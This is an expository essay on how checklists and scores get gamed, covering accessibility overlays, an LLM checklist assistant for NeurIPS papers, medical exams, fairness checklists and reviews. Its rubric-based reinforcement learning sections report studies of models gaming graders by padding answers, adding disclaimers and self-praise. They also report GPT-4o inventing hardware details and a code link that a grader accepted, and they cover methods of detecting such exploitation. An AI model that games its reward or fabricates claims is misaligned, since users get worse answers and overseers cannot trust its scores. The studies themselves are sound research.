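Website owners often install an accessibility overlay by pasting in one line of code. When somebody opens a page, this script changes the version in their browser, for example by adding image descriptions or adjusting colours. These changes are temporary and aren't intended to alter the site's own code permanently, according to a government complaint quoted by the law firm Hudson Cook. If the owner stops paying for the script, the site's original accessibility barriers return.

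A checker that inspects the page after the script has run tests the altered version. If a clinic publishes its opening hours as a picture and the overlay describes it as "sign on a wall", the picture passes, but a blind visitor still doesn't know when the clinic opens. A button can also pass when the overlay gives it a name unrelated to what it does.

An overlay can also add problems. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) cites studies in which overlays conflicted with screen readers, hid barriers that were still there and gave site owners a false sense of compliance. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, notes that people have published tools and guides for blocking one company's overlay, evidently because some users find websites easier to use without it.

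That company, accessiBe, sold an overlay called accessWidget. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of misleading customers. According to the FTC's complaint, accessiBe claimed that its line of code would immediately meet 30% of the requirements in the web accessibility guidelines, and that its AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours. The FTC alleged that in a number of instances the product failed on basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images, and that accessiBe had presented paid advertisements as impartial articles and reviews.

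accessiBe settled, and in April 2025 the FTC approved a final order requiring it to pay $1 million. The company may no longer claim that its automated products can make any website comply with the guidelines, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. It also may not present reviews as independent when they aren't. According to Mondaq, the order lasts 20 years and requires the company to file compliance reports every year.

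The case settled, so no court tested the allegations. accessiBe admits none of them in *Our response to the FTC settlement* and says they were largely based on outdated information. The case was also about advertising, so it doesn't show how often an overlay improves an automated score while leaving a barrier in place.

Fear of lawsuits helps explain why site owners bought accessiBe. One advertisement, quoted by the law firm Fredrikson, offered compliance with accessibility guidelines and US disability law in 48 hours for $490 a year. An owner worried mainly about being sued may care more about that promise than about whether a blind customer can reach the checkout. Yet Fredrikson says that many companies using accessiBe have been sued over inaccessible websites, so buying it didn't reliably protect them.

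### A language model checks the checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to answer 15 questions about their own papers, such as whether they report error bars and describe the computers they used. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues built an assistant for the 2024 conference that used GPT-4 to compare each answer and justification with the paper's text (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). It gave advice and marked each answer as raising no significant concerns or needing improvement. Only each paper's authors saw its results, which did not affect the conference's decisions.

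Volunteers made 234 submissions, covering 184 distinct papers. In every submission, the assistant marked at least 8 of the 15 answers as needing improvement, and in more than half, 12 or more. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful, about 20 percentage points fewer than had expected to. In 52 written comments about problems, 20 authors complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. One said the assistant had mistaken a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the set-up.

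In the survey, 70% of the authors also said they would make changes. Of the 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned improving the justifications on the checklist, while 6 mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing. Those six changes would improve the papers themselves, because other researchers need such details to repeat the work. A better justification can direct a reviewer to the right part of the paper, but it doesn't supply anything the paper lacks. Five authors said they had received useful advice but the page limit left no room to follow it.

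Authors submitted 40 papers a second time and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. The table shows how the assistant's marks changed, excluding one paper whose first checklist was blank.

| What the author changed on a question | Mark improved | Mark got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the answer nor the justification | 7% | 12% |
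| The justification | 13% | 5% |
| The answer | 15% | 2% |

Rewriting helped a little, but most marks stayed the same. Some marks changed even when the author had not revised their response to that question, either because the paper had changed or because the assistant was inconsistent. Three authors changed their answer about error bars from "no" to "yes", but the researchers compared the checklists rather than the papers, so it isn't clear whether those authors had added error bars or reconsidered what counted as error bars.

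The researchers then tested whether an author could get better marks without changing the paper. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, with three attempts for each paper. They graded the best versions three more times so that a single lucky mark wouldn't decide the result. Average marks rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

Some of the rewritten justifications were false. GPT-4o described hardware that the paper never mentioned and made up a web address for the code, and the assistant gave both full marks. The assistant had the paper, so it could have noticed that the hardware wasn't in the text, but it couldn't open links. Other marks may have risen because GPT-4o explained true statements more clearly, so the 14 questions don't measure how often false claims raised a mark. A newer model might well catch the invented hardware, but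 it would have to visit the address to find out that there was no code.

### When scoring leads to repairs

The GMC assesses its examiners and actors as well as its candidates. Each year PLAB examiners see how their marks compare with their colleagues' marks, and staff may ask those who differ consistently to retrain. Cope and Cullen report that differences between parallel circuits of the examination have shrunk in recent rounds. That may be a real improvement, but examiners' marks can also converge because they avoid very high and very low marks. The new mark descriptions may also have helped reduce the differences.

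The actors' case is clearer because staff watch videos of their performances, so an actor can't get a better report by writing a more persuasive account. In 2025 staff produced 782 reports, which identified actors who strayed from the script or forgot to give candidates information they needed. Staff have removed some of the actors who didn't improve.

Inspecting the evidence probably makes the most difference. PLAB candidates get no marks for describing how they would carry out a physical examination, because the examiner is there to watch them do it. A conference could likewise have somebody open the link and run the code. That takes longer than reading a justification, so organisers might do it for a random sample of papers without telling authors which ones.

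Whether to publish the items depends on what they require. An author who doesn't know that readers want error bars can't add them, so the NeurIPS checklist has to be public. Publication does little harm when the easiest way to meet an item is to do what it is meant to encourage. If a shop's website passes only when testers can complete a purchase with the keyboard, the easiest way to pass is to fix the keyboard controls, whereas if it passes whenever its images have descriptions, the owner can write anything in them. An examination is different because it is meant to find out what candidates do without being told. One student in the British study said it was possible to get full marks by memorising the lists.

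People also have less reason to pretend when little depends on the score. *Content-Specific Checklists*, from the US health agency AHRQ, summarises an experiment in which doctors training in cardiology used a checklist while reading ECGs. They averaged 0.39 errors with it and 1.04 without it. The researchers counted mistakes in the readings, so the doctors would have gained nothing by ticking a box without looking. But low stakes don't guarantee that a checklist will help. In another study, a checklist improved the accuracy of heart examinations only from 46% to 51%, and only when doctors could gather more information while using it.

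None of these studies varied publicity, inspection and stakes separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. The stakes can also differ between questions. The NeurIPS instructions warn authors that reviewers will look unfavourably on a "no" to the question of whether the paper's claims match its results, but say reviewers will be told not to penalise honesty about limitations. Authors who believe this have less reason to hide a weakness, so readers are more likely to learn about it.

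## What happens when models are trained on a rubric

Medical students who expect to be graded with a checklist learn to ask more questions, and training on a rubric can change a language model in a similar way. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, developers use rubric scores as rewards, so the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. Reinforcement learning had already worked well in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Software can't check medical advice this way, so a model grader marks it against written criteria.

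### How a score becomes a reward

For each question, the model writes several answers, often 16. A model grader marks each answer against the criteria, and the reward is usually a weighted sum, the share of the available points that the answer earned. Training software then compares the answers to the same question. In one widely used method, it calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward for that question) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards

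The software adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become likelier and answers with a negative one become rarer.

Suppose the calendar assistant writes four answers about the dentist appointment, with rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are 0, 0, +1.4 and −1.4. The answer that scored 0.8 is the one that offers to switch off reminders. The user never mentioned reminders, but if that offer keeps raising the reward, the assistant will eventually make it in almost every answer.

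### A grader that gives credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two problems that can make a reward misleading. The grader may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even accurate grading rewards worse answers.

Researchers at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the grading but did not influence the training.

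Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training grader had marked as not met at the previous check but now marked as met. They then calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
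| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the apparent progress was grading error. The true share may be higher, because a criterion counted as an error only if all three panel models rejected it. The share may have risen because the model was getting better at fooling the grader. It would also have risen if the model had few real improvements left to make, since ordinary grading mistakes would then make up more of the new credits.

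HealthBench, which has its own criteria and grader, provides evidence that the answers did get worse later in training with the weak grader. The original model scored 0.214. With the weak grader, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. So training on a rubric did improve the model by this measure, but the model trained with the weak grader lost part of its improvement.

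The researchers had a model sort 53,447 of the wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for instance by naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or never supported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader reduces all three kinds of mistake without eliminating any of them.

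### Better scores, worse answers

The central result comes from the medical run with the strong grader, where grading error was a small problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

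| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training nearly tripled the average length of an answer, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, probably because most of the reward came from presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something. When a language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for 500 questions, presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content accounted for 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, such as advice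 to consult a doctor, which a model can add to any answer.

This imbalance is hard to avoid because an author can't list every way an answer might go wrong, as the planted dosage errors showed. HealthBench is somewhat better balanced, with 76.1% of its weight on presence-based criteria. The trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench questions and by 1.02 on the others. That fits the explanation, but the questions and their authors also differed.

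The panel models that graded without the rubric still had instructions. They were told to rate conciseness and relevance, which penalizes long answers, and to count specific false claims. An answer with five or more errors got the lowest mark for factual correctness, however many correct statements it contained. In a related analysis, answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed. So the lower mark for correctness may largely reflect longer answers with more room for mistakes. That is still bad for a patient, who has more false statements to read, but the lower mark doesn't show that the model became less knowledgeable.

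Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their judges are all models and that the link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is a correlation. Human experts had marked some answers against criteria, and the panel of judges agreed with them about as well as physicians agree with each other on HealthBench. But no physicians compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, judging each answer as a whole. Each setting also had only one training run.

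In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two other models, judging without a rubric, also preferred the original model's medical answers to those of the rubric-trained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, however, one judge preferred the original model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The medical result therefore looks fairly solid, but a single model's overall preference is a poor substitute for a person's.

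### Adding criteria or changing the formula

The obvious remedy for a rubric that omits conciseness and accuracy is to add them. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) tried this with the same small model and source of medical rubrics. One version added two criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Another gave more weight to the existing criteria about things to avoid.

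They also tried a different formula, which combines the rubric score with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct:

reward = 2 × precision × rubric score ÷ (precision + rubric score)

Suppose an answer earns 80% of the rubric points but only a quarter of its sentences are necessary and correct. Its reward is 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 ÷ 1.05, or 0.38. If the model cuts the padding until three quarters of the sentences qualify, but the rubric score falls to 70%, the reward rises to 0.72. With a weighted sum, the same edit would have lowered the reward.

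| Training reward | Rubric score | Precision | Average characters | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Weighted sum with two added criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Weighted sum with more weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

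The added criteria probably did little because these medical rubrics average about 30 items, so two more can't outweigh the rest. In the new formula, low precision reduces the value of every point. The test that produced the 68% somewhat favored this formula, because the judge used the instructions from the Scale AI study and so looked for much the same qualities that the formula rewards. With differently worded instructions, the figure was 85%. The method also relies on the training grader to identify necessary sentences. When the grader judged this directly, its decisions correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models, so the researchers had it match sentences to criteria instead and count a sentence as necessary only if it contributed enough to meeting them.

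*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum itself. The study trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and gave it two HealthBench scores, one based on the criteria written for each conversation and one based on the physicians' consensus criteria, which include whether an emergency referral is clear.

| Training reward | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
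|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups where all must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the grader | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that fails it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the score is a weighted sum, correctly deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance can earn no more points than reminding them to drink water, which is much easier. The researchers tested this before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and a harmless paraphrase changed it by about the same amount. After training, the model's reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and met neither of the physicians' criteria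 for that case.

Changing only how the criteria combine recovered roughly a third of the loss. Having a grader read the whole list and give one overall score worked as well as the most elaborate grouping, much as surgeons' global ratings held up against their checklists. But every trained version remained far below the original model on the consensus criteria.

### Hiding some of the criteria

The simplest remedy is to use a stronger grader. In the Scale AI study, this reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But training requires a grade for every criterion of every answer, and strong graders can be expensive. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in training because its stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost at least 20 times as much for the same amount of text.

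Their dropout method hides a random selection of criteria, typically 30% or 50%, at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which earns credit for being "well-organized" whatever the summary contains. This habit earns nothing when that criterion is hidden, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well.

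Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and had both graders score it every 20 steps on questions from other benchmarks. With no criteria hidden, the medical score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training grader kept rising to 72%. Hiding half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score for steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Hiding 60% of them lowered the medical score slightly, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

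Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping there would have produced a better model than training with dropout to the end. But a developer couldn't tell from the training grader's score when the model had peaked.

The medical gains may also be partly due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics with half the criteria hidden. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout, so dropout added three points in one run and nothing in the other. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

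Hiding criteria independently works less well when two of them reward the same habit. If each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time, and the rest of the time at least one still rewards that habit. A second version of the method therefore hides similar criteria together. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the repeated setting, where the other pair of runs would have shown a 1.1-point loss.

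*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that methods like dropout leave the defects in the rubric, and proposes repairing them before training starts.

### Detecting exploitation during training

A developer can stop a run at the right moment by having a stronger grader check it regularly, but there are cheaper signals. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model being trained write ten answers to each question with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

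gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. With the weak graders, the gap stopped improving partway through training. In all four runs, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the best score from the three-model panel, while the weak grader's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The method needs no outside grader, but it counts an answer as good if it follows the rubric, so it can't detect omissions in the rubric.

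In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced reward hacking to test methods of detecting it. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary rubric reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

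The researchers then built an AI agent that reads the training logs without seeing the bonus. It compares early and late answers, looks for patterns that have spread among the high-scoring ones, and narrows down when they began. The agent detected exploitation in all six runs and, in its best version, dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined samples from 16 fixed points in the run one point at a time, missed exploitation in three of the six. Self-praise at the end of an answer may look harmless in isolation, but it is easier to notice when hardly any answers included it 200 steps earlier. General-purpose coding agents also detected exploitation in all six runs, but dated the start less accurately.

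All six runs contained exploitation, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real grader may have several. The bonuses were flaws in the grading, so it is still unknown whether the agent could detect a quality that the rubric left out. Wang and colleagues also note that the agent finds exploitation but doesn't correct it.

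### Charging for length

Longer answers can collect more points on a benchmark even without further training, so OpenAI built a length penalty into HealthBench Professional. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, gives the formula, and *MDIA* (2026), on a system of several medical AI agents, gives the rate:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

Suppose an answer of 6,000 characters scores 0.70. It is 4,000 characters over the 2,000-character baseline, so it loses 4,000 × 0.0000294, or about 0.12, and its adjusted score is 0.58. An answer shorter than the baseline gains a little.

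Adjusting scores for answer length can change a ranking. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6-sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment and trailed it by 57.8 to 59.1 afterward, because Claude Opus 5 wrote much longer answers.

Padding can still raise the expected score despite the length penalty. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per task. If they carry equal points, meeting one more adds 0.5, so an extra 4,000 characters raise the expected score if they have more than about a 24% chance of meeting another criterion. With eleven equal criteria, meeting one more would add only 0.09, less than the penalty for those characters.

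A length penalty also penalizes useful sentences. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but that a model averaging about 520 characters per answer scored no better than one averaging about 230. The graders were apparently rewarding content, and longer answers often cover more. *MDIA* found that its system's answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, because they left out important points. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. Adding instructions about length cut the system's average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, so people adapt to this rule too. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for length and warns that it doesn't remove length's influence on scores.

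Training on a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE*, the original model's answers averaged 683 tokens (words or parts of words). They averaged 425 after training on human-written rubrics and 364 after training on a reusable list of criteria. Shorter answers can still contain other shortcuts, according to the paper. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum answer length during training to test whether brevity would prevent the drop in the model's score on the physicians' consensus criteria. Answers became 42% shorter, but the score only rose from 26.0 to 27.1, about half of the model's score before training.

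## What a review does besides reaching a verdict

Even if a better grader and a fairer formula made the calendar assistant's score predict the reviewers' verdict every time, a company that skipped the review meetings could miss problems outside the five criteria. For example, someone from customer support might mention at a meeting that some users share their calendar with a carer, who also sees every suggestion. None of the criteria concerns carers. An engineer might object that carers need the information, and the product manager might agree to ask a few of them and report back within a month. The verdict would still match the score's prediction, but the team would have discovered a problem nobody had listed and made one person responsible for looking into it.

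The score's accuracy might also depend on the review meetings. If engineers protect private appointments because they expect reviewers to ask about them, almost no version will expose them, and a score that doesn't measure privacy can still predict every verdict. Once the reviews stop, engineers have less reason to be careful, and the score won't fall if a version exposes private appointments.

### A fairness checklist written with practitioners

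Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for discussing fairness (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). More than half were product managers, data scientists and machine-learning engineers, and the rest included designers, software engineers and consultants. The researchers held 14 interviews, then 27 workshops in which participants commented on each item in a draft and discussed how a team might use or misuse the checklist.

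Most participants worked at companies with no formal way to deal with fairness. Colleagues often noticed problems because they happened to sit near each other or meet in a hallway. People who raised concerns could get a reputation for slowing everyone down, and one participant described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Participants hoped that a checklist would give individuals the standing to speak up. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, which lets someone stop a release without being seen as a troublemaker. Others wanted help because they worried about fairness but didn't know what to ask.

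The resulting *AI Fairness Checklist* covers a product from the first idea to changes after launch, and few of its items have a yes-or-no answer. For one item, a team considers how the planned system might harm different groups, for instance by stereotyping them, and weighs those harms against the expected benefits. The checklist also warns that considering each group separately can hide harms to people who belong to several. A hiring tool could treat women and older applicants each fairly on average, yet still unfairly reject older women.

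The checklist sets no fairness thresholds, partly because participants feared how teams would use them. One said that teams could easily game a requirement to meet a certain number of criteria without making anything fairer. Another recalled colleagues who completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed their product was secure. Participants also worried that managers rewarded for looking responsible would do only the minimum.

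These are hopes and fears, since Madaio and colleagues had not yet tested the checklist with working teams. They recruited their volunteers largely through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the volunteers may also have cared more about fairness than most of their colleagues. Earlier research they cite offers some support, as nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. But many items on a surgical checklist are simple checks, so people may gain the standing to speak mainly from having an official moment to do so, which even a plain list of boxes can provide.

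Giving affected people a say proved harder. Most participants thought their teams would struggle to consult them, often because the teams lacked the resources. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a researcher working on predictive policing who asks the police for feedback but never speaks to residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol. Even teams that had consulted affected communities weren't sure how to weigh their views against those of paying customers. A review can give these people a chance to speak, but somebody still has to invite them and act on what they say.

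### What teams learn by adapting a checklist

Four years later, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined how 13 practitioners from seven organisations, three of whom had used the same checklist before, would adapt it to their own products. Adapting it took extra work that colleagues and employers undervalued, but it could help a team develop a shared language for fairness. It also started arguments about values and who owned the process, so a team may learn from adapting a checklist without settling who is accountable for the result.

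Adapting a document too little can leave gaps. The 2024 study describes a team that used a template to document one dataset, then modified the template for a second dataset that seemed similar. The template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, and completing every box would not have revealed the gap.

Particular people do much of the teaching. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners who had worked on fairness with co-workers in other roles, and found that they went beyond their job descriptions to explain abstract ideas in terms those co-workers could use. An engineer who reads only a fairness score misses that explanation, although a well-written criterion can teach something too.

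Teams can also practise on real or invented cases. *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a checklist of open questions for people who work on AI in healthcare. In a one-hour session, trainees typically list five to ten ethical questions about a particular project, but this doesn't show that they found the right questions. Replying to critics who had suggested measuring and comparing people's ethical concerns, Aucouturier and Grinbaum accept that a number might help a group agree, but insist that the final judgment must come from dialogue.

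### Reviewing software that listens to emergency calls

When somebody's heart stops, a bystander has to call the ambulance. If the dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest, they can talk the caller through chest compressions. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions, and Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised only about 75% of cardiac arrests. In autumn 2020, the city's emergency service began using AI software that listens to calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest.

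*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021) describes how a team reviewed this software using Z-Inspection, a procedure for assessing both an AI system and the people and organisations around it. The team included philosophers, cardiologists, lawyers, social scientists, engineers and patient representatives. After checking for conflicts of interest, they worked through scenarios of how people would use the software and described each problem in their own words. They then had to agree which of the European expert group's four ethical principles and seven requirements each problem fell under, check the developers' claims against evidence, and revise their list of problems.

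A clinician might write, for example, that dispatchers won't trust an alert without a reason. An engineer might add that software simple enough to give reasons would miss more cardiac arrests. The team could file both comments under transparency and human oversight, but it would still have the original comments, which show that explaining alerts conflicts with catching cardiac arrests. In a final phase, the team proposes compromises and makes recommendations to the people in charge, and a log records the whole process.

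A fixed questionnaire fits some systems badly. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, reflect on five Z-Inspection cases, including the one in Copenhagen. They found that many of the robustness questions in ALTAI, the European self-assessment list, concerned cyberattacks, although the devices they were assessing weren't connected to the internet. They also point out that a review can consider whether AI is the right solution, whereas comparing AI systems on a benchmark assumes that it is.

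It is less clear how much these reviews change the systems. The Copenhagen paper was written while the review was still going on, and the software was already in use. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) reports that Z-Inspection has brought healthcare systems closer to ethical principles and increased trust among the people involved, but the claim is general and cites research by the procedure's own developers. A list of recommendations and the change that followed each one would be more convincing. The clearest change that Vetter and colleagues describe is to Z-Inspection itself. They revised it after each case and kept only the revisions that proved useful in at least one other assessment.

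Z-Inspection is voluntary, and its recommendations are not binding. The experts work unpaid, so they have no financial reason to please a system's owner, but they carry out each assessment jointly with that owner. In Copenhagen, the researcher who had led the software's development co-wrote the paper. His knowledge was surely useful, but his involvement made the review less independent. A team can also use the procedure before building anything. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), it helped designers assess their initial decisions about a genetic test for diabetes risk.

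### Value capture

A score can also change what people want. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes two friends on a long European holiday who turned down the opera because it involved too little walking and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached the daily target on their step counters. Nguyen, a philosopher, doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. In his account, value capture has three conditions:

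- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, such as a number.
- They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions.

This differs from gaming a score, because people who game a score usually know that it isn't what they care about. Nguyen illustrates the difference with research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. After a magazine began ranking the schools, those that fell lost donations and applicants, so administrators had to pursue a higher rank whatever they believed. Many prospective students, though, came to care about the ranking itself. Before the rankings, applicants had to choose between schools with different missions, which made them consider what they wanted from a legal career.

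Using a number doesn't always lead to value capture. Someone can count steps for three months, notice that they feel no healthier, and stop. But value capture can also happen while people describe their values in the same words as before. The calendar company's staff might sincerely say they care about users' attention, yet use only the score to judge whether each new version respects it. If users then complained about a week of notifications, the staff might dismiss the complaint because the score hadn't moved.

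Nguyen argues that people and groups do better when they adjust their values to their own experience. He was miserable as a rock climber while he pursued harder and harder grades, and happier once he aimed to move gracefully. But large institutions need measures that strangers can apply in the same way and add up. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. Only locals could judge that, so distant officials preferred the acre, which is the same size everywhere but doesn't show how many people the land can feed. Officials can't let each village redefine the acre, so anyone who adopts such a measure as their own value gives up the adjustments that would have made it suit them.

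One objection is that people often choose this. They buy a step counter for motivation, and it may help them do what they had already decided to do. Nguyen agrees that the trade is sometimes worthwhile, but replies that agreeing to adopt a value doesn't make it fit. Another objection is that all values come from other people anyway. Nguyen answers that a friend taught him to love jazz but he then developed his own taste, and that the harm comes from never adapting the values we adopt.

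Nguyen thinks choosing better metrics won't solve the problem, because any metric that works across a large institution will have it, even if the people it affects help to choose it. In a lightly fictionalised example, humanities staff at his university agreed to push for 5% more posts and, in the longer term, 20% more people of colour among the faculty. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but the group had no way to track it. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge argues that people who want measures to reflect stakeholders' values haven't shown that successful measurement leaves enough freedom to do so. Even if both are right, some metrics can be better than others. A test that followed users for a month would still simplify respect for attention, but much less than a word count does.

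The journalist Yascha Mounk raised another problem in an interview with Nguyen. As the forum post *Metrics* summarises it, people without metrics often can't tell whether their work is achieving anything. Nguyen's account accepts numbers as evidence if people regularly check them against their fuller aims. A review gives a team a set time to do that, but can't guarantee that anyone will. Nguyen himself admits in his book *The Score* that he doesn't "have a great answer" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

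Nguyen's examples show that value capture is possible, and he cites research suggesting that it is common. But his examples come from fitness, education and government, so it is still unclear how often it happens to teams that build AI.

### What a conversation can't do

People don't speak as equals in a review meeting. One designer who worked on the fairness checklist had watched senior staff tell a room of mostly junior colleagues to act ethically and not worry about their careers, which is hard advice to follow. Some NASA reviewers also felt pressure to change their scores, despite a formal process for dissent. The speaker's rank matters less when there is a fixed requirement. One participant told Madaio and colleagues that, with an accessibility checklist, it didn't matter if only one person raised a problem. Teams that had once released products with accessibility faults now held those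 products back.

A conversation may also leave no record. If two engineers settle a fairness problem in a hallway, the next team can't learn from their reasoning, and no one can later ask why they chose that solution. Z-Inspection's log preserves more, but outsiders may not see all of it, because a system's owner can ask the experts to sign confidentiality agreements and can restrict what they publish.

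Deliberation also takes time. According to van Vledder, Vetter and colleagues, a Z-Inspection pilot on software that maps Dutch heathland from satellite images ran from May 2022 to January 2023. Part of its purpose was to gain experience with the method, so a routine review might be faster. But nobody needs even an hour of discussion to decide that a form field should have a label. Holding such a fix until the next review would prolong the problem for people who use screen readers.

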